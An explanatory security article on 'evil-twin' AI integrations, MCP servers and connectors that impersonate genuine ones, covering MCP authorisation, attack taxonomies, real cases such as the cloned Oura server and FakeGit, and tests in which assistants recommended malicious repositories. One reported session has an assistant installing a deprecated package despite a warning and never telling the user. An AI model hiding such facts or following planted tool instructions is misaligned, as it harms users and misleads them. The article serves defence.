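# Evil-twin integrations that stay connected to AI assistants

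## How AI assistants connect to outside services

An integration is any software that lets an AI assistant read data from an outside service, such as an email account or a company database, or act in it. ChatGPT users know integrations as apps or plugins, Claude users know them as connectors, and developers mostly call them MCP servers. An evil-twin integration is malicious software that passes for a genuine integration. If someone mistakes it for the genuine one and approves it, then, like the genuine one, it can receive data and carry out actions whenever the assistant uses it, until someone revokes the approval.

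How useful that position is to an attacker depends on how the connection works. Most assistants now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, introduced in November 2024. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026. The main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the revision's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

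### The parts

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three parts: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as ChatGPT or Claude Desktop. It runs the conversation, passes text to the language model and handles user consent. The host creates a client for each integration, a small component that communicates with exactly one server. The server is the program on the integration's side, and anybody can write one. The first design principle in the MCP architecture guide is that servers should be extremely easy to build.

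An MCP server offers the assistant tools, each of which performs one operation, such as "send email" or "search contacts". According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool comes with a name, a description and a format for its inputs, which the model uses to decide what to call. The server's publisher writes all of this text, so it can't distinguish a genuine mail server from a copy. Names do little to establish who the publisher is. A tool's name need only be unique within its own server, and the specification warns clients against using server names to tell servers apart, since two servers can have the same name.

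### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user has connected an email integration, attaches a PDF to a conversation and types "email this invoice to the client".

By then, the client has already fetched the list of tools from the MCP server, and the host has given the model their descriptions along with the conversation. The model matches the request to a tool such as "send email" and fills in the recipient, subject line, message and attachment. The user never gave an address, so the model has to take it from earlier in the conversation or look it up with another tool.

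At this point the host can pause and ask the user for approval. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that clients show the user the inputs before sending them, to guard against data leaks. Because these are only recommendations, a product can comply with MCP and still send the invoice without asking.

The client then sends the call to the MCP server. Before July 2026, a client and server began with a handshake and could keep a session open across many calls. The new revision of the protocol drops both, so every request carries its own protocol version and client details. The developer Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that security checks must therefore cover every call, not just the start of a session. An integration can stay connected without an open session as long as it has an entry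 in the assistant's settings and, usually, a working credential.

The MCP server now has the inputs, and its code determines what happens to them. An honest server contacts the email service, presents a credential for the user's account and sends the message. It can also reply that it needs something else first, such as a confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer. When it finishes, the server returns a result, typically a line of text reporting that the email was sent. The client passes the result to the model, which tells the user.

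Each party has a different view of all this:

- The user has the original request, perhaps a confirmation prompt, and the assistant's closing sentence.
- The model has the conversation, the tool descriptions and the result.
- The MCP server has the recipient, the message and the invoice.
- The email service has a finished message from an application that holds valid access to the account. It has no view of the conversation behind it.

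Only the MCP server communicates with both the assistant and the email service, and the assistant's account of what happened is based on the text the server returned. If the server had delivered the invoice properly and also copied it somewhere else, its exchange with the assistant would have been the same.

By design, MCP servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host is responsible for enforcing this. A service may still receive more than the inputs to a call. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says an app may use relevant context from users' conversations and, if they have turned Memory on, information ChatGPT has stored about them. Apps may also receive the user's IP address, device type and approximate location.

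### Local and remote servers

The transport rules in Model Context Protocol (2026) define one standard method for connecting to local MCP servers and another for remote ones. A local server is a program that the client starts on the user's machine and exchanges messages with through the program's input and output. A remote server runs on its developer's machines, and the client reaches it over the web at a fixed address.

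A local server runs with the user's privileges. The Model Context Protocol guide to local servers gives an example in which the user lets Claude access files by adding an entry to a settings file. The entry names the program to run and the folders it may touch, and Claude Desktop starts that program at every launch. The guide warns that the server can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. The folder list therefore restrains only a server whose code respects it. Restraining any other server requires a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach.

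Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends sandboxes but does not require them. It does require clients that offer one-click set-up to first show the user the exact command in full and get explicit approval. This rule is sensible, but users who cannot read commands will find it hard to judge what they are approving. Set-up has meanwhile become easier. Anthropic's *Getting started with local MCP servers on Claude Desktop* describes packages that install with a single click, as easily as browser extensions.

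"Local" refers to where a server's code runs, and a local server can still send data elsewhere. A local email server, for example, has to contact the email service over the internet and can contact other addresses too.

The user never has a copy of a remote server's code, so they cannot scan or compare it. The developer can also change the program without touching the user's machine, which is a significant problem after approval. Connecting a remote server does not by itself give it access to the user's files. It receives what the assistant sends it, plus any access to outside accounts that the user grants.

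According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, Claude contacts remote servers from Anthropic's cloud even when the user is working in the desktop application. A company that monitors only its own network would therefore not see a direct connection from an employee's laptop to the server.

### Grants, tokens and keys

The MCP server in the example needed access to a mailbox. Applications usually get such access through OAuth, the standard behind the familiar screen where users decide whether an application may use their account. OAuth lets users grant access without sharing their password.

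Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the procedure between an assistant and a remote MCP server:

1. The client sends a request with no credential. The server refuses it and points to an authorization server, the system that signs users in and issues credentials.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The user signs in, reads what access the client wants and agrees.
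3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code, which the client exchanges for an access token.
4. The client attaches the access token to every later request.

An OAuth grant is the record of a user's consent. An access token is a credential issued under that grant, and anyone who holds the token can use it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the service receiving them, so it recommends short-lived access tokens.

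The access a user grants can outlast a short-lived access token, however. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The user sees no new consent screen, so the software can keep renewing its access after the user has clicked "allow" once and forgotten about it.

Scopes limit what a grant allows. For example, one scope might cover reading files and another writing them. Under the specification, clients should request only the scopes they need, but the MCP server determines which those are, because the client must treat the scopes the server lists as authoritative for the current operation. If the server's refusal lists none, the client requests every scope the server advertises, which is supposed to be a minimal set. When a later operation needs more, the client asks the user again for consent, this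 time to the old and new scopes together. A careful user can catch an excessive request on the consent screen, but a twin's publisher is counting on users being less careful.

All of this covers only the connection between the assistant and the MCP server. To reach the mailbox, the server needs a separate token from the email service, because the specification forbids it from passing along the token it received from the client. Sending the invoice can therefore involve two grants, one that lets the assistant use the MCP server and one that lets the MCP server use the mailbox. If the email company runs the MCP server itself, the mailbox access can stay inside the company. Whoever runs the MCP server holds the mailbox token, which is the one worth stealing, and the assistant might never have it.

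Authorization is optional in MCP, and local servers are not supposed to follow this procedure. They take credentials from their environment, which is a set of values the host passes to the server when starting it. The credential is often an API key, a fixed string that a service issues to identify an account. The guide to local servers shows a search service's API key written directly into the Claude Desktop settings file.

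Unlike an OAuth grant, an API key pasted in this way comes with no consent screen listing what it allows. It carries whatever access the service attached to it. Because the key doesn't change between uses, a copy keeps working until the key expires or someone cancels it. An unsandboxed local server can read the user's files, including any settings file that holds keys for other integrations.

Remote connectors can also use fixed keys, which Claude stores encrypted and sends with each request. Everyone in an organisation who uses such a connector shares the same key and has the same access to the service, whereas OAuth normally ties each employee to their own account.

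### Four decisions that look like one

"Approving" an integration can refer to any of at least four decisions. Different people can make them, and each is recorded in a different place.

| Decision | Who makes it | Where the record sits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing in a directory | The directory's operator | The directory's catalogue | Until the operator or publisher withdraws the listing |
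| Installation | The user or an administrator | The assistant account, or a settings file on the machine | Until someone removes the entry |
| Account authorisation | Usually the user, on a sign-in page | The authorization server, with tokens on the software's side | Until the grant expires or someone revokes it |
| Permission for an action | The user, at a prompt or in settings | The pending call, or the assistant's permission settings | One call, or until someone changes the setting |

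A directory is a catalogue of integrations. Anthropic's directory listed over 950 MCP servers on 28 July 2026, according to *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026). A listing makes an integration easy to find. Some operators review what they list, but Anthropic's verification is not a security audit, according to its directory guide. Users can also connect Claude to an unlisted server by typing in any suitable address. When a provider changes the address behind a directory entry, existing Claude connections keep using the old address.

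Installing an integration registers it with the assistant. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, a user can register an integration for a single project, for all of their own projects, or for everyone who works on a shared project. Shared entries are stored in a file that is copied with the project's code. According to Anthropic's reference for Claude Code, a newly copied project cannot approve its own servers, so the user has to approve them. Without such a rule, downloading someone's code could also install their integrations.

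Account authorisation can remain valid after a user removes an integration. When a user removes a remote server, Claude Code deletes the tokens it had stored for that server but does not revoke them at the authorization server that issued them. Running a separate logout command before removal revokes the tokens if the authorization server supports revocation.

Action permissions determine when the assistant asks the user before acting. ChatGPT's options range from "Always ask", through permission for reading and low-risk actions, to "Allow all actions". OpenAI offers this last option only for eligible apps or accounts and says it carries elevated risk. Claude has an "Allow always" button for individual tools. The "allow" options are standing approvals, which the user gives once and which stay in force for later uses. Tightening them does not disconnect the app. OpenAI explains that changing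 a permission only changes when ChatGPT asks before using access the app already has.

ChatGPT requires explicit confirmation for each financial transaction through a plugin, whatever permission the user has saved for the app. Claude's Research feature, by contrast, can call tools from a user's connectors without further approval. Before starting Research, users should disable any tool that can change outside data, Anthropic advises.

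Users understandably treat these decisions as one, because the products combine them. Pressing "Install" in ChatGPT may also start the account connection. In organisations, Claude now lets an administrator authorise a connector once for everybody. Employees in the right groups then find it connected when they first log in, without having chosen the integration, installed it or seen a consent screen.

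## What makes an integration an evil twin

An integration is an evil twin if someone mistakes it for the genuine one, its controller is malicious, and it holds a standing approval. If nobody mistakes it for anything else, it is ordinary malware that the user installed under its own name. If its controller is honest, it is an unofficial copy, and many of those are useful. A look-alike without a standing approval either hasn't deceived anyone yet or has to deceive them again each time it needs approval.

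A user or an administrator can make the mistake, but it can also happen inside the assistant. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who registers a tool under the same name as a legitimate database query tool, but with higher priority, so that calls to that name reach the attacker's tool. A user's queries can then go to the wrong place even if the user connected the right database integration.

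The controller is whoever can change what the software does and collect the data it receives. The controller need not have written the code, since a twin can consist almost entirely of code copied from the genuine integration.

### A term from Wi-Fi

*'Evil twin' hotspots are a new menace for Wi-Fi Internet users* (2005) reports a January 2005 warning about these hotspots from Phil Nobles of Cranfield University in the UK. RCR Wireless News' *Vulnerability and responsibility* (2005) dates the arrival of the term "evil twin" to the same month. Internet News' *Meeting the "Evil Twin"* explains that an attacker gives their own base station the same network name as the local hotspot or company network, then jams the real one or knocks users off it. When the users reconnect to the name they know, the attacker can intercept their traffic.

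As with a Wi-Fi network, an AI integration's familiar name doesn't prove who is behind the connection. An integration is easier to fake, though, because the attacker doesn't have to be near the victim or disable the genuine service, and can even use that service to do the job the user asked for. An approved integration also stays connected wherever the user goes, whereas a Wi-Fi user escapes an evil twin by moving out of range.

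### What researchers call it

Most papers on AI integrations use terms other than "evil twin". *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) sorts threats to MCP into 23 types and uses the closest term, "impersonation", for an attacker who runs an MCP server that copies the name, description and tool definitions of a trusted one. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) pairs impersonation with "naming collision" and traces both to clients that find servers by name and description instead of cryptographic evidence.

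*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats and uses "identity spoofing" for servers with confusingly similar names, such as two that differ only in their hyphens or underscores. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) includes "package name squatting" in its list of 49 attacks. *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (2025) uses "tool squatting" more broadly, for registering fake tools, tampering with descriptions and hosting a deceptive server.

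"Tool shadowing" is the term most likely to mislead, because it has two meanings. For Acharya and Gupta, a shadowing tool has the same name as a legitimate tool, or a similar description, and intercepts calls meant for it. In *MCP Guardian* (2025), shadowing means that one tool's description changes how the assistant uses another, trusted tool. Its example is a tool for adding numbers that doesn't resemble an email tool, but whose description contains an instruction to redirect outgoing email. Song, Shen and colleagues call much the same thing a "puppet attack" in *Beyond the Protocol* (2025).

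| Taxonomy | Nearest entry to an evil twin | Term for a harmful change after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Acharya and Gupta | Impersonation | Post-approval mutation |
| Shen and colleagues | Identity spoofing; tool shadowing | Rug pull |
| Rostamzadeh and colleagues | Package name squatting; tool shadowing | Rug pull |
| Chang and colleagues | Trusted agent spoofing | No close match; "rug pull" refers to a compromised registry or mirror |
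| Song and colleagues | None | Rug pull |

None of the entries in the middle column requires a lasting approval. Song and colleagues have no entry for look-alikes because they assume an attacker who runs a malicious server, whatever it looks like. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) makes the same assumption. Figures for malicious MCP servers therefore don't measure evil twins specifically. Researchers have also tested look-alikes less than other attacks. Acharya and Gupta compared three sets of MCP security tests and found that all three cover malicious tool descriptions, but only one covers impersonation.

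### Poisoned, changed, compromised and abandoned integrations

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description, where the user is unlikely to see them. An integration can do this without impersonating another. Acharya and Gupta cite a demonstration in which a "Fact of the Day" tool extracted a user's entire WhatsApp history. An evil twin of an email integration has less need for hidden instructions, because the assistant sends it email in normal use. Poisoning becomes useful to a twin when its controller wants data from the user's other integrations.

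A rug pull is a harmful change to an integration after approval. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe a tool that passes review because reviewers see only its stated purpose, interface and expected behaviour, then misbehaves once in use. A twin can work this way, but it can also steal data from its first day. A publisher who previously acted honestly under their own name can also carry out a rug pull, but the integration is then not a twin.

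With a compromised genuine integration, the user approved the right software from the right publisher, and an attacker got in afterwards, for example by taking over the publisher's account or tampering with a component the integration depends on. Checking the publisher's identity would not have helped. An honest publisher can release a clean version of a compromised integration, but an evil twin has no clean version, so the only sensible response is to remove it.

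An abandoned integration becomes an evil twin if an attacker claims its package name or repository after the original maintainer has left, which Acharya and Gupta call dependency hijacking. Anyone who still has the old integration approved may then receive the attacker's software under the name they trusted. This meets all three conditions, even though the attacker didn't have to persuade anyone to approve it. An abandoned integration that nobody has taken over may have unfixed security flaws, but it isn't a twin.

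These categories overlap. For example, a copied email integration whose tenth version adds hidden instructions is an evil twin, a rug pull and a case of tool poisoning. Defenders need all three labels because each requires a different check: who publishes the integration, whether it has changed, and what instructions its descriptions contain.

### Hard cases

Suppose a publisher copies a genuine email integration line for line, lets it work properly for months and then adds code that sends the publisher every outgoing message. The package postmark-mcp did roughly this in 2025. If the publisher planned the theft from the start, the copy was an evil twin from its first approval. If they were honest at first and later changed their mind, or sold the package to a criminal, it became one then.

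Outsiders usually can't tell these histories apart, because the early code is identical. The definition therefore depends partly on an intention that nobody can check in advance. But a user or administrator can check whether the publisher is the company it appears to be, and the copy fails that test from the first day, whatever the publisher intends. It makes sense to refuse an integration for that reason, without waiting for evidence of malice.

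The package mcp-server-github is harder to classify. Someone other than the Model Context Protocol organisation published it on npm, the main public catalogue of JavaScript packages, under a name very similar to that of the official GitHub server. The official name began with the organisation's scope, a prefix reserved for one npm account or organisation, while mcp-server-github had no scope. *Malicious code in mcp-server-github (npm)* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, reports that installing the package ran a script that sent information to an address the package's author controlled, including the computer's name, the current folder, the operating system and details of the installing software.

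The OSV record, first published on 9 June 2026, calls this a supply-chain attack. It warns users to treat any computer with the package as fully compromised and to replace all its secrets. The behaviour it describes is much milder, with no theft of passwords or tokens. The receiving address also contains the words "canary log", and security researchers use "canary" for a harmless tripwire. The package's author may have been a researcher counting mistaken installations, though someone scouting for victims could have collected the same data.

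Mistaken identity is clear in this case, and malice is likely but unproven. Standing approval is doubtful. The script ran during installation, before any assistant could call a tool, and the record describes no working MCP server. Still, a user who had entered the package's name in an assistant's settings would have left it there for later launches. Song and colleagues point out that common launch programs fetch an MCP server again at each launch, so the package's author could have supplied a working server later. On this evidence, mcp-server-github was a squatted name that could have become a twin.

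The fake Clawdbot extension raises a different problem because it had no original to copy. Clawdbot was an AI assistant that suddenly became popular in early 2026, and its developers had never published an extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Attackers published a fake one called "ClawdBot Agent". *Fake Clawdbot VS Code Extension Installs ScreenConnect RAT* (Eriksen, 2026) reports that the security company Aikido detected it on 27 January and Microsoft quickly removed it.

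The extension worked as advertised, with a choice of seven AI providers. Each time the editor started, the extension also contacted the attackers' server for instructions and could install a copy of ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-support program, configured to connect to the attackers. If one download route failed, it could try others.

This extension should count as an evil twin because users believed it came from a genuine publisher. It made no difference to them whether that publisher had ever made such an extension. If anything, the lack of an original helps the attacker, because users who search find no official version to compare. Installing the extension gave it standing approval to run at every start without asking again.

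Imitations of the assistant itself fall just outside the definition. The AiFrame campaign consisted of 30 Chrome extensions, with more than 260,000 users in total, that posed as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or general AI helpers. Zargarov, a researcher at the browser security company LayerX, found that they used the same code and servers. Their interface was a web page loaded from the operators' server and displayed over whatever the user was viewing, so the operators could change what the extensions did after Chrome Web Store reviewers had looked at them. The store had given several of them its "Featured" label.

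Fifteen of the extensions had code written specifically for Gmail. They read the text of messages on the screen, sometimes including drafts, and sent it to the operators' servers when the user asked for a summary or a suggested reply. Google removed one extension in February 2025, and an identical copy appeared under a new name less than two weeks later.

The AiFrame extensions had a false identity, malicious operators and lasting permission from the browser, but they took the assistant's place, whereas an evil-twin integration connects to a genuine assistant. An AiFrame extension would therefore not appear among the integrations in the user's real ChatGPT or Claude account, and disconnecting everything there would leave it running in the browser.

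### Skill squatting on voice assistants

Researchers studied look-alike integrations years before MCP. Amazon lets outside developers add "skills" to its voice assistant Alexa, and users open a skill by saying its name. For *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2018), Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues played Alexa recordings of 188 words from 60 speakers. Alexa often misheard 24 of the words, each in a consistent way. An attacker could exploit such errors by giving a malicious skill the name that Alexa hears by mistake.

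The researchers tested this with 27 pairs of skills in a private developer environment, and the wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of them. Requests for "Coal" went to "Call" every time, while requests for "Boil" never went to "Boyle". They also found 381 pairs of existing skills with confusable names, but no clear evidence that anyone had squatted a name on purpose.

Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Dangerous Skills* that a polite request could open the wrong Alexa skill. Alexa chose the skill with the longest matching name, so "open Capital One please" could open a malicious skill called "Capital One Please" instead of the bank's. They published four harmless skills that competed with a popular one for sleep sounds, and 2,699 people used them within a month. They also described "voice masquerading", in which a skill pretends to close or to hand over to another skill but keeps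 listening. AiFrame is closer to voice masquerading, since a masquerading skill can impersonate the assistant itself.

Unlike evil twins, Alexa skills did not have a user's standing approval. Kumar and colleagues note that from April 2017 users could talk to a skill without first enabling it. This made squatting easier because nobody had to install anything, but the squatter received a request only when Alexa confused the two skills' names. A user who said the name more clearly the next day would reach the right skill.

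*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021) examined 90,194 skills from seven national stores and found no substantial malicious squatting. Some developers had squatted their own skills so that Alexa would open them more reliably. Attackers still had the opportunity, because the researchers could publish skills under the names of well-known companies and, once Amazon had approved a skill, could change the code on its server without triggering another review.

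Perhaps criminals saw little to gain. A squatted Alexa skill received a few spoken requests, whereas an email or database integration can receive documents and credentials for as long as it stays connected. Some abuse may also have gone unseen, because the researchers could compare names and test which skill opened but could not inspect the code on other developers' servers. Either way, the lack of known abuse of Alexa skills is weak reassurance about AI integrations, where the Clawdbot and AiFrame operators have already targeted real users.

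### Four assumptions behind a standing approval

Someone who gives a standing approval relies on four assumptions: the publisher is who it seems to be, the integration will stay as it was at approval, someone would notice if either of these were false, and withdrawing the approval will end the access. With an evil twin, the first assumption is usually false from the start. How much damage it does depends largely on whether the other three hold.

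If the publisher is not who it seems to be, the user has given access to a stranger. Reading the permission screen carefully may not help, because a fake email integration can ask for the same access the real one needs. Shen and colleagues note that MCP does not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, so trust depends on a web address or a location on the user's machine. An address is decent evidence of the publisher's identity if it comes from the real company's own website, but one from a search result or directory entry is only as reliable as whoever put it there.

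If an integration changes after a user approves it, the approval extends to software that nobody examined, even though the original decision may have been sound. Each later change makes even a thorough review less informative. Shen and colleagues (March 2026) found no mechanism in MCP for a client to verify that a tool's definition or code was unchanged since approval.

If nobody notices that an integration is a twin, its approval has no practical end date. Users have no reason to complain about a twin that works, which is why Eriksen considered the working features of the fake Clawdbot extension so dangerous. Song and colleagues showed 20 people a mock directory in which four of the 12 MCP servers were malicious. The participants struggled to pick out the malicious servers, even when asked to look for them. The study is too small to give a reliable detection rate, but its participants had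 the listings in front of them and a reason to be suspicious, unlike someone who connected an integration months ago.

Withdrawing approval for an integration may not end its access, so a user can stop worrying too early. Tokens can remain after an integration is removed, as they can in Claude Code. Eriksen told victims of the fake Clawdbot extension to uninstall ScreenConnect separately, check for anything that might restart it, and replace any API keys they had typed into the extension.

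## How look-alike integrations get chosen and installed

Before anyone can approve an evil twin, it has to be selected by a person reading a project page, a directory that copied the listing from elsewhere, or the assistant itself. Each has to judge whether the publisher is who it seems to be, relying mostly on the name, description, code and signs of popularity that the publisher supplied, all of which attackers have faked.

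### The cloned Oura server

Oura sells a ring that collects data on its wearer's sleep and readiness. In early 2025 Tomek Korbak, an engineer at OpenAI, published an MCP server that lets an assistant query that data. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a February report from an AI security company, describes how the criminals behind the SmartLoader malware used a copy of Korbak's server as bait. They had previously spread SmartLoader mainly among people looking for pirated software.

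The preparation took months:

1. About three months before the report, a GitHub account published a copy of Korbak's project with no malware in it. Four more accounts then copied that copy. GitHub calls such copies forks and shows how many a project has, so this one appeared to have a following.
2. About a month later, a new account published another copy, this time with malware in the download package. Its list of contributors included the earlier accounts but left out Korbak.
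3. The attackers submitted this version to directories, including one called MCP Market, where it appeared among genuine servers.

The code on the project page matched Korbak's. The malware was in an extra file inside the archive that users downloaded, so a careful developer could have read the code on GitHub, found nothing wrong and still run the malware. Checking whether Oura had published the server wouldn't have helped either, because the genuine one was also an individual's project. To recognize the fake, users would have had to know that Korbak wrote the original, and the malicious page had dropped Korbak's name. MCP Market still listed the malicious version when The Hacker News' *SmartLoader Attack Uses Trojanized Oura MCP Server to Deploy StealC Infostealer* (2026) came out. Straiker writes that the clone exposed thousands of people, but gives no number of downloads or infections.

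Straiker treats Korbak's absence from the contributor list as proof that one group ran all the accounts. That absence is good evidence that whoever published the malicious copy wanted to hide its origin. The evidence against the individual accounts is weaker. They were new, behaved alike, and made their changes at around the same time. One has the same user name as a writer on the blog of Glama, an established MCP directory, and someone who works with MCP servers may have ordinary reasons to copy one. Neither article carries a correction.

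The malicious copy was real, but the attackers may have controlled fewer than the five supporting accounts Straiker counted, since anyone can write another developer's name into a project's history.

### What installation guides tell people to do

People also install integrations by following tutorials. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 guides to installing MCP servers. About 93 of them (73%) tell the reader to run a server straight from a GitHub address using npx, a command that fetches a JavaScript package and starts it in one step. These guides include no check that the code is what its author released, so the procedure would not catch a link to a twin, whether the guide's writer included it by mistake or on purpose.

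The survey also gives percentages for four routes by which malicious servers reach users: 34% for look-alike package names, 28% for tampering with a component that a popular server depends on, 23% for misleading tutorials and similar deception, and 15% for poisoned marketplaces for code-editor extensions. The figures add up to 100, so each is presumably a share of some total, but Maloyan and Namiot don't say which one. They can't be shares of actual attacks, because the sample consisted of guides. The researchers may have sorted the guides by the danger each left its readers most exposed to. Without an explanation, the ranking isn't a sound basis for a security team to decide what to defend first.

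They put look-alike names at the top on the grounds that npm and similar catalogues lack protection for namespaces. But npm does reserve scopes for their owners. It doesn't make people notice when a scope is missing, as it was from the name mcp-server-github.

### Directories that copy the attacker's page

Besides the health tracker, the SmartLoader operators used a much larger operation called FakeGit to spread the same malware. Island, which makes a browser for businesses, describes FakeGit in *AgentBaiting* (2026), published in July. It confirmed about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, created by about 6,600 accounts. Roughly 1,400 of the repositories related to AI. More than 800 posed as MCP servers or as skills (packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that equip an assistant for a particular task).

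Many of these fakes promised access to tools people use at work, such as Gmail, WhatsApp, Databricks (a data analysis platform) and Jenkins (which automates software builds). Island classed 62% of the fake skills and servers as aimed at companies or their developers. One account closely copied an established developer's profile, with a name that differed by one character, and published its own MCP server under that identity. Another fake copied a collection of skills that had more than 67,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The copy had only 63, but that can look respectable to someone who hasn't seen the original.

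Public directories then increased the exposure of the fake skills and servers. Island found more than 600 listings for them on directories including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. It couldn't tell whether the directories had indexed them automatically or someone had submitted them. Some listings, such as Glama's page for a supposed Gmail server, reproduced the repository's README, the introductory page its publisher writes, with the installation instructions and the link to the malware.

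A user who found that server on GitHub and then checked it on Glama would have read the attacker's text both times, though the two pages look like independent sources. Island advises against treating a directory listing as a sign of legitimacy, which is right for directories that index whatever they find. Directories that review their entries offer somewhat more assurance, but Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that even dedicated scanners missed a test fake.

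FakeGit is better evidence of how people and assistants choose look-alikes than of what a connected twin does. The fake Databricks server advertised 263 tools, but its archive held three files and no MCP server. Running it infected the computer without connecting anything to an assistant, so it lacked the standing approval that defines an evil twin. Other attackers have since published fake servers with instructions for adding them to an assistant's settings. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) describes two of these, both for cryptocurrency exchanges, which the security company Apiiro reported in November.

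### Why 14 million downloads is not 14 million victims

Island also measured more than 14 million downloads for FakeGit as a whole, but doesn't give a separate figure for the fake MCP servers and skills. The total comes from about 200 of the 7,600 repositories, which kept the malware in a part of GitHub that publishes download counts. Island's three examples are a web page parser, a résumé parser and an image generator, with about 340,000 downloads between them. Thousands of other repositories kept the malicious archive among their ordinary files, where GitHub publishes no count, so the real total could well be higher.

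The number of victims could still be far lower than the number of downloads. A downloaded archive does nothing until someone opens it and runs the program inside. One person can download a file several times, and security scanners and other automated systems also download files. The operators may also have downloaded their own files to make them look popular. They inflated their projects' stars and forks, according to Xakep's *7600 репозиториев на GitHub распространяют малварь SmartLoader* (2026).

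The 200 repositories averaged about 70,000 downloads each, which seems high for obscure projects. Automated traffic could plausibly explain much of this, but the count doesn't separate automated downloads from those made by people.

### Assistants that go looking

In what Island calls "AgentBaiting," a user asks an AI assistant for an integration. The assistant finds a malicious repository, mistakes its README for ordinary documentation, and passes the attacker's instructions to the user, who trusts the assistant.

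Island tried this with three assistants. It asked Claude Code to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts and explain how to install it. Claude Code searched the web, followed the results through a directory to GitHub, and opened two repositories that fitted the request, one genuine and one malicious. It recommended the genuine one, but also presented the malicious one as an alternative and repeated its README's instructions, which included clicking past a Windows security warning.

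In other runs, Claude Code examined the same malicious repository more closely, found its contents suspicious and refused to recommend it. Xakep describes another case in which Claude Code copied a malicious repository to the test machine unprompted, then judged the files suspicious and stopped without running them. The outcome seems to have depended on whether the assistant read only the README, which was written to persuade, or also opened the files, which revealed that the repository was malicious.

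Gemini and ChatGPT did worse on the one request Island reports for them, for a link to a free Walmart MCP server. Gemini's first recommendation was a malicious repository with only five stars. ChatGPT listed the same repository among three options and recommended it as the best place to start.

These results show that all three assistants could find and pass on malicious repositories without anyone giving them a link. Island doesn't report how many runs it made or how many went wrong, so we can't tell how often this happens. Both requests asked for something free, which may have steered the assistants towards unofficial projects. In the Gemini and ChatGPT tests, a person would still have had to download the file and run it.

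### Choosing between near-identical descriptions

An assistant may find both the genuine integration and its twin. If the twin's publisher has copied the genuine description, both fit the user's request equally well, and small differences in wording can decide which one the model picks.

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for AI agents that hand tasks to other agents in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*. Each agent in the system they used publishes a card with its name, description and address. The researchers duplicated the card of an agent that books plane tickets, changed one feature at a time, and had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro assign 106 booking requests.

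| Difference between the two cards | Card the models preferred | How often they chose it |
|---|---|---|
| One name was three times as long | The shorter name | 96.7% |
| One description repeated the same text three times | The longer description | 89.6% |
| One description was positive, the other negative | The positive one | About 98% |
| Both descriptions had a similar tone | The slightly more positive one | 84% |

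In the second row, the models chose the longer description about nine times in ten, even though it contained no extra information. All the remaining requests went to a third agent that coordinates the others. The models tended to pick this agent when a request was vague.

The 98% result matters less in practice, because no honest publisher writes a negative description of its own product. The 84% result is closer to what a twin's publisher could achieve by making the genuine description a little more enthusiastic. In the trial that showed a preference for short names, the duplicate had the longer name and lost. A twin would benefit from that preference only if the genuine integration had a long name and the attacker could think of a convincing shorter one.

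Qiao and colleagues tested agents rather than MCP tools, using one kind of task and two models that are no longer current. They also don't mention varying the order of the cards, and order can sway a model too. Their exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to today's assistants. But MCP tools have the same underlying problem, because the publisher writes the tool's description just as it writes an agent's card. The problem arises when an assistant searches for an integration to install, and again at every request if the user has connected both the genuine integration and its twin.

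### Names the model remembers or makes up

When a developer types "set up a GitHub MCP" without naming a package, the assistant may take a name from its training data instead of searching for one. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* covers research by Glow Labs, part of a security company, which read transcripts of real coding sessions. In one session, the assistant chose an older MCP server that Anthropic had released as a reference example over the one that GitHub itself maintains. The older server's maintainers had already archived it in May 2025 and no longer fix its security flaws.

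In 98% of the sessions, the name apparently came from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package by name. Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an assistant had installed or suggested a deprecated server, meaning one whose maintainers advise against using it. A session in which the assistant picked the current GitHub server would not have been in the sample, so the 98% is not the rate at which assistants choose outdated servers.

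Looking up a package before installing it doesn't reliably help. In one session, the assistant checked npm, received a deprecation notice, installed the package anyway and never told the user.

The deprecated servers are genuine, not evil twins, but the study is relevant because the name a model remembers reflects who published what when the model was trained. npm doesn't let owners delete packages this popular, so the names stay taken, and an attacker would have to break into an owner's account to use them. Registering a similar name is much easier. A model that recalled the official GitHub server's name without its scope might have produced something like mcp-server-github, although there is no evidence that any assistant installed that package.

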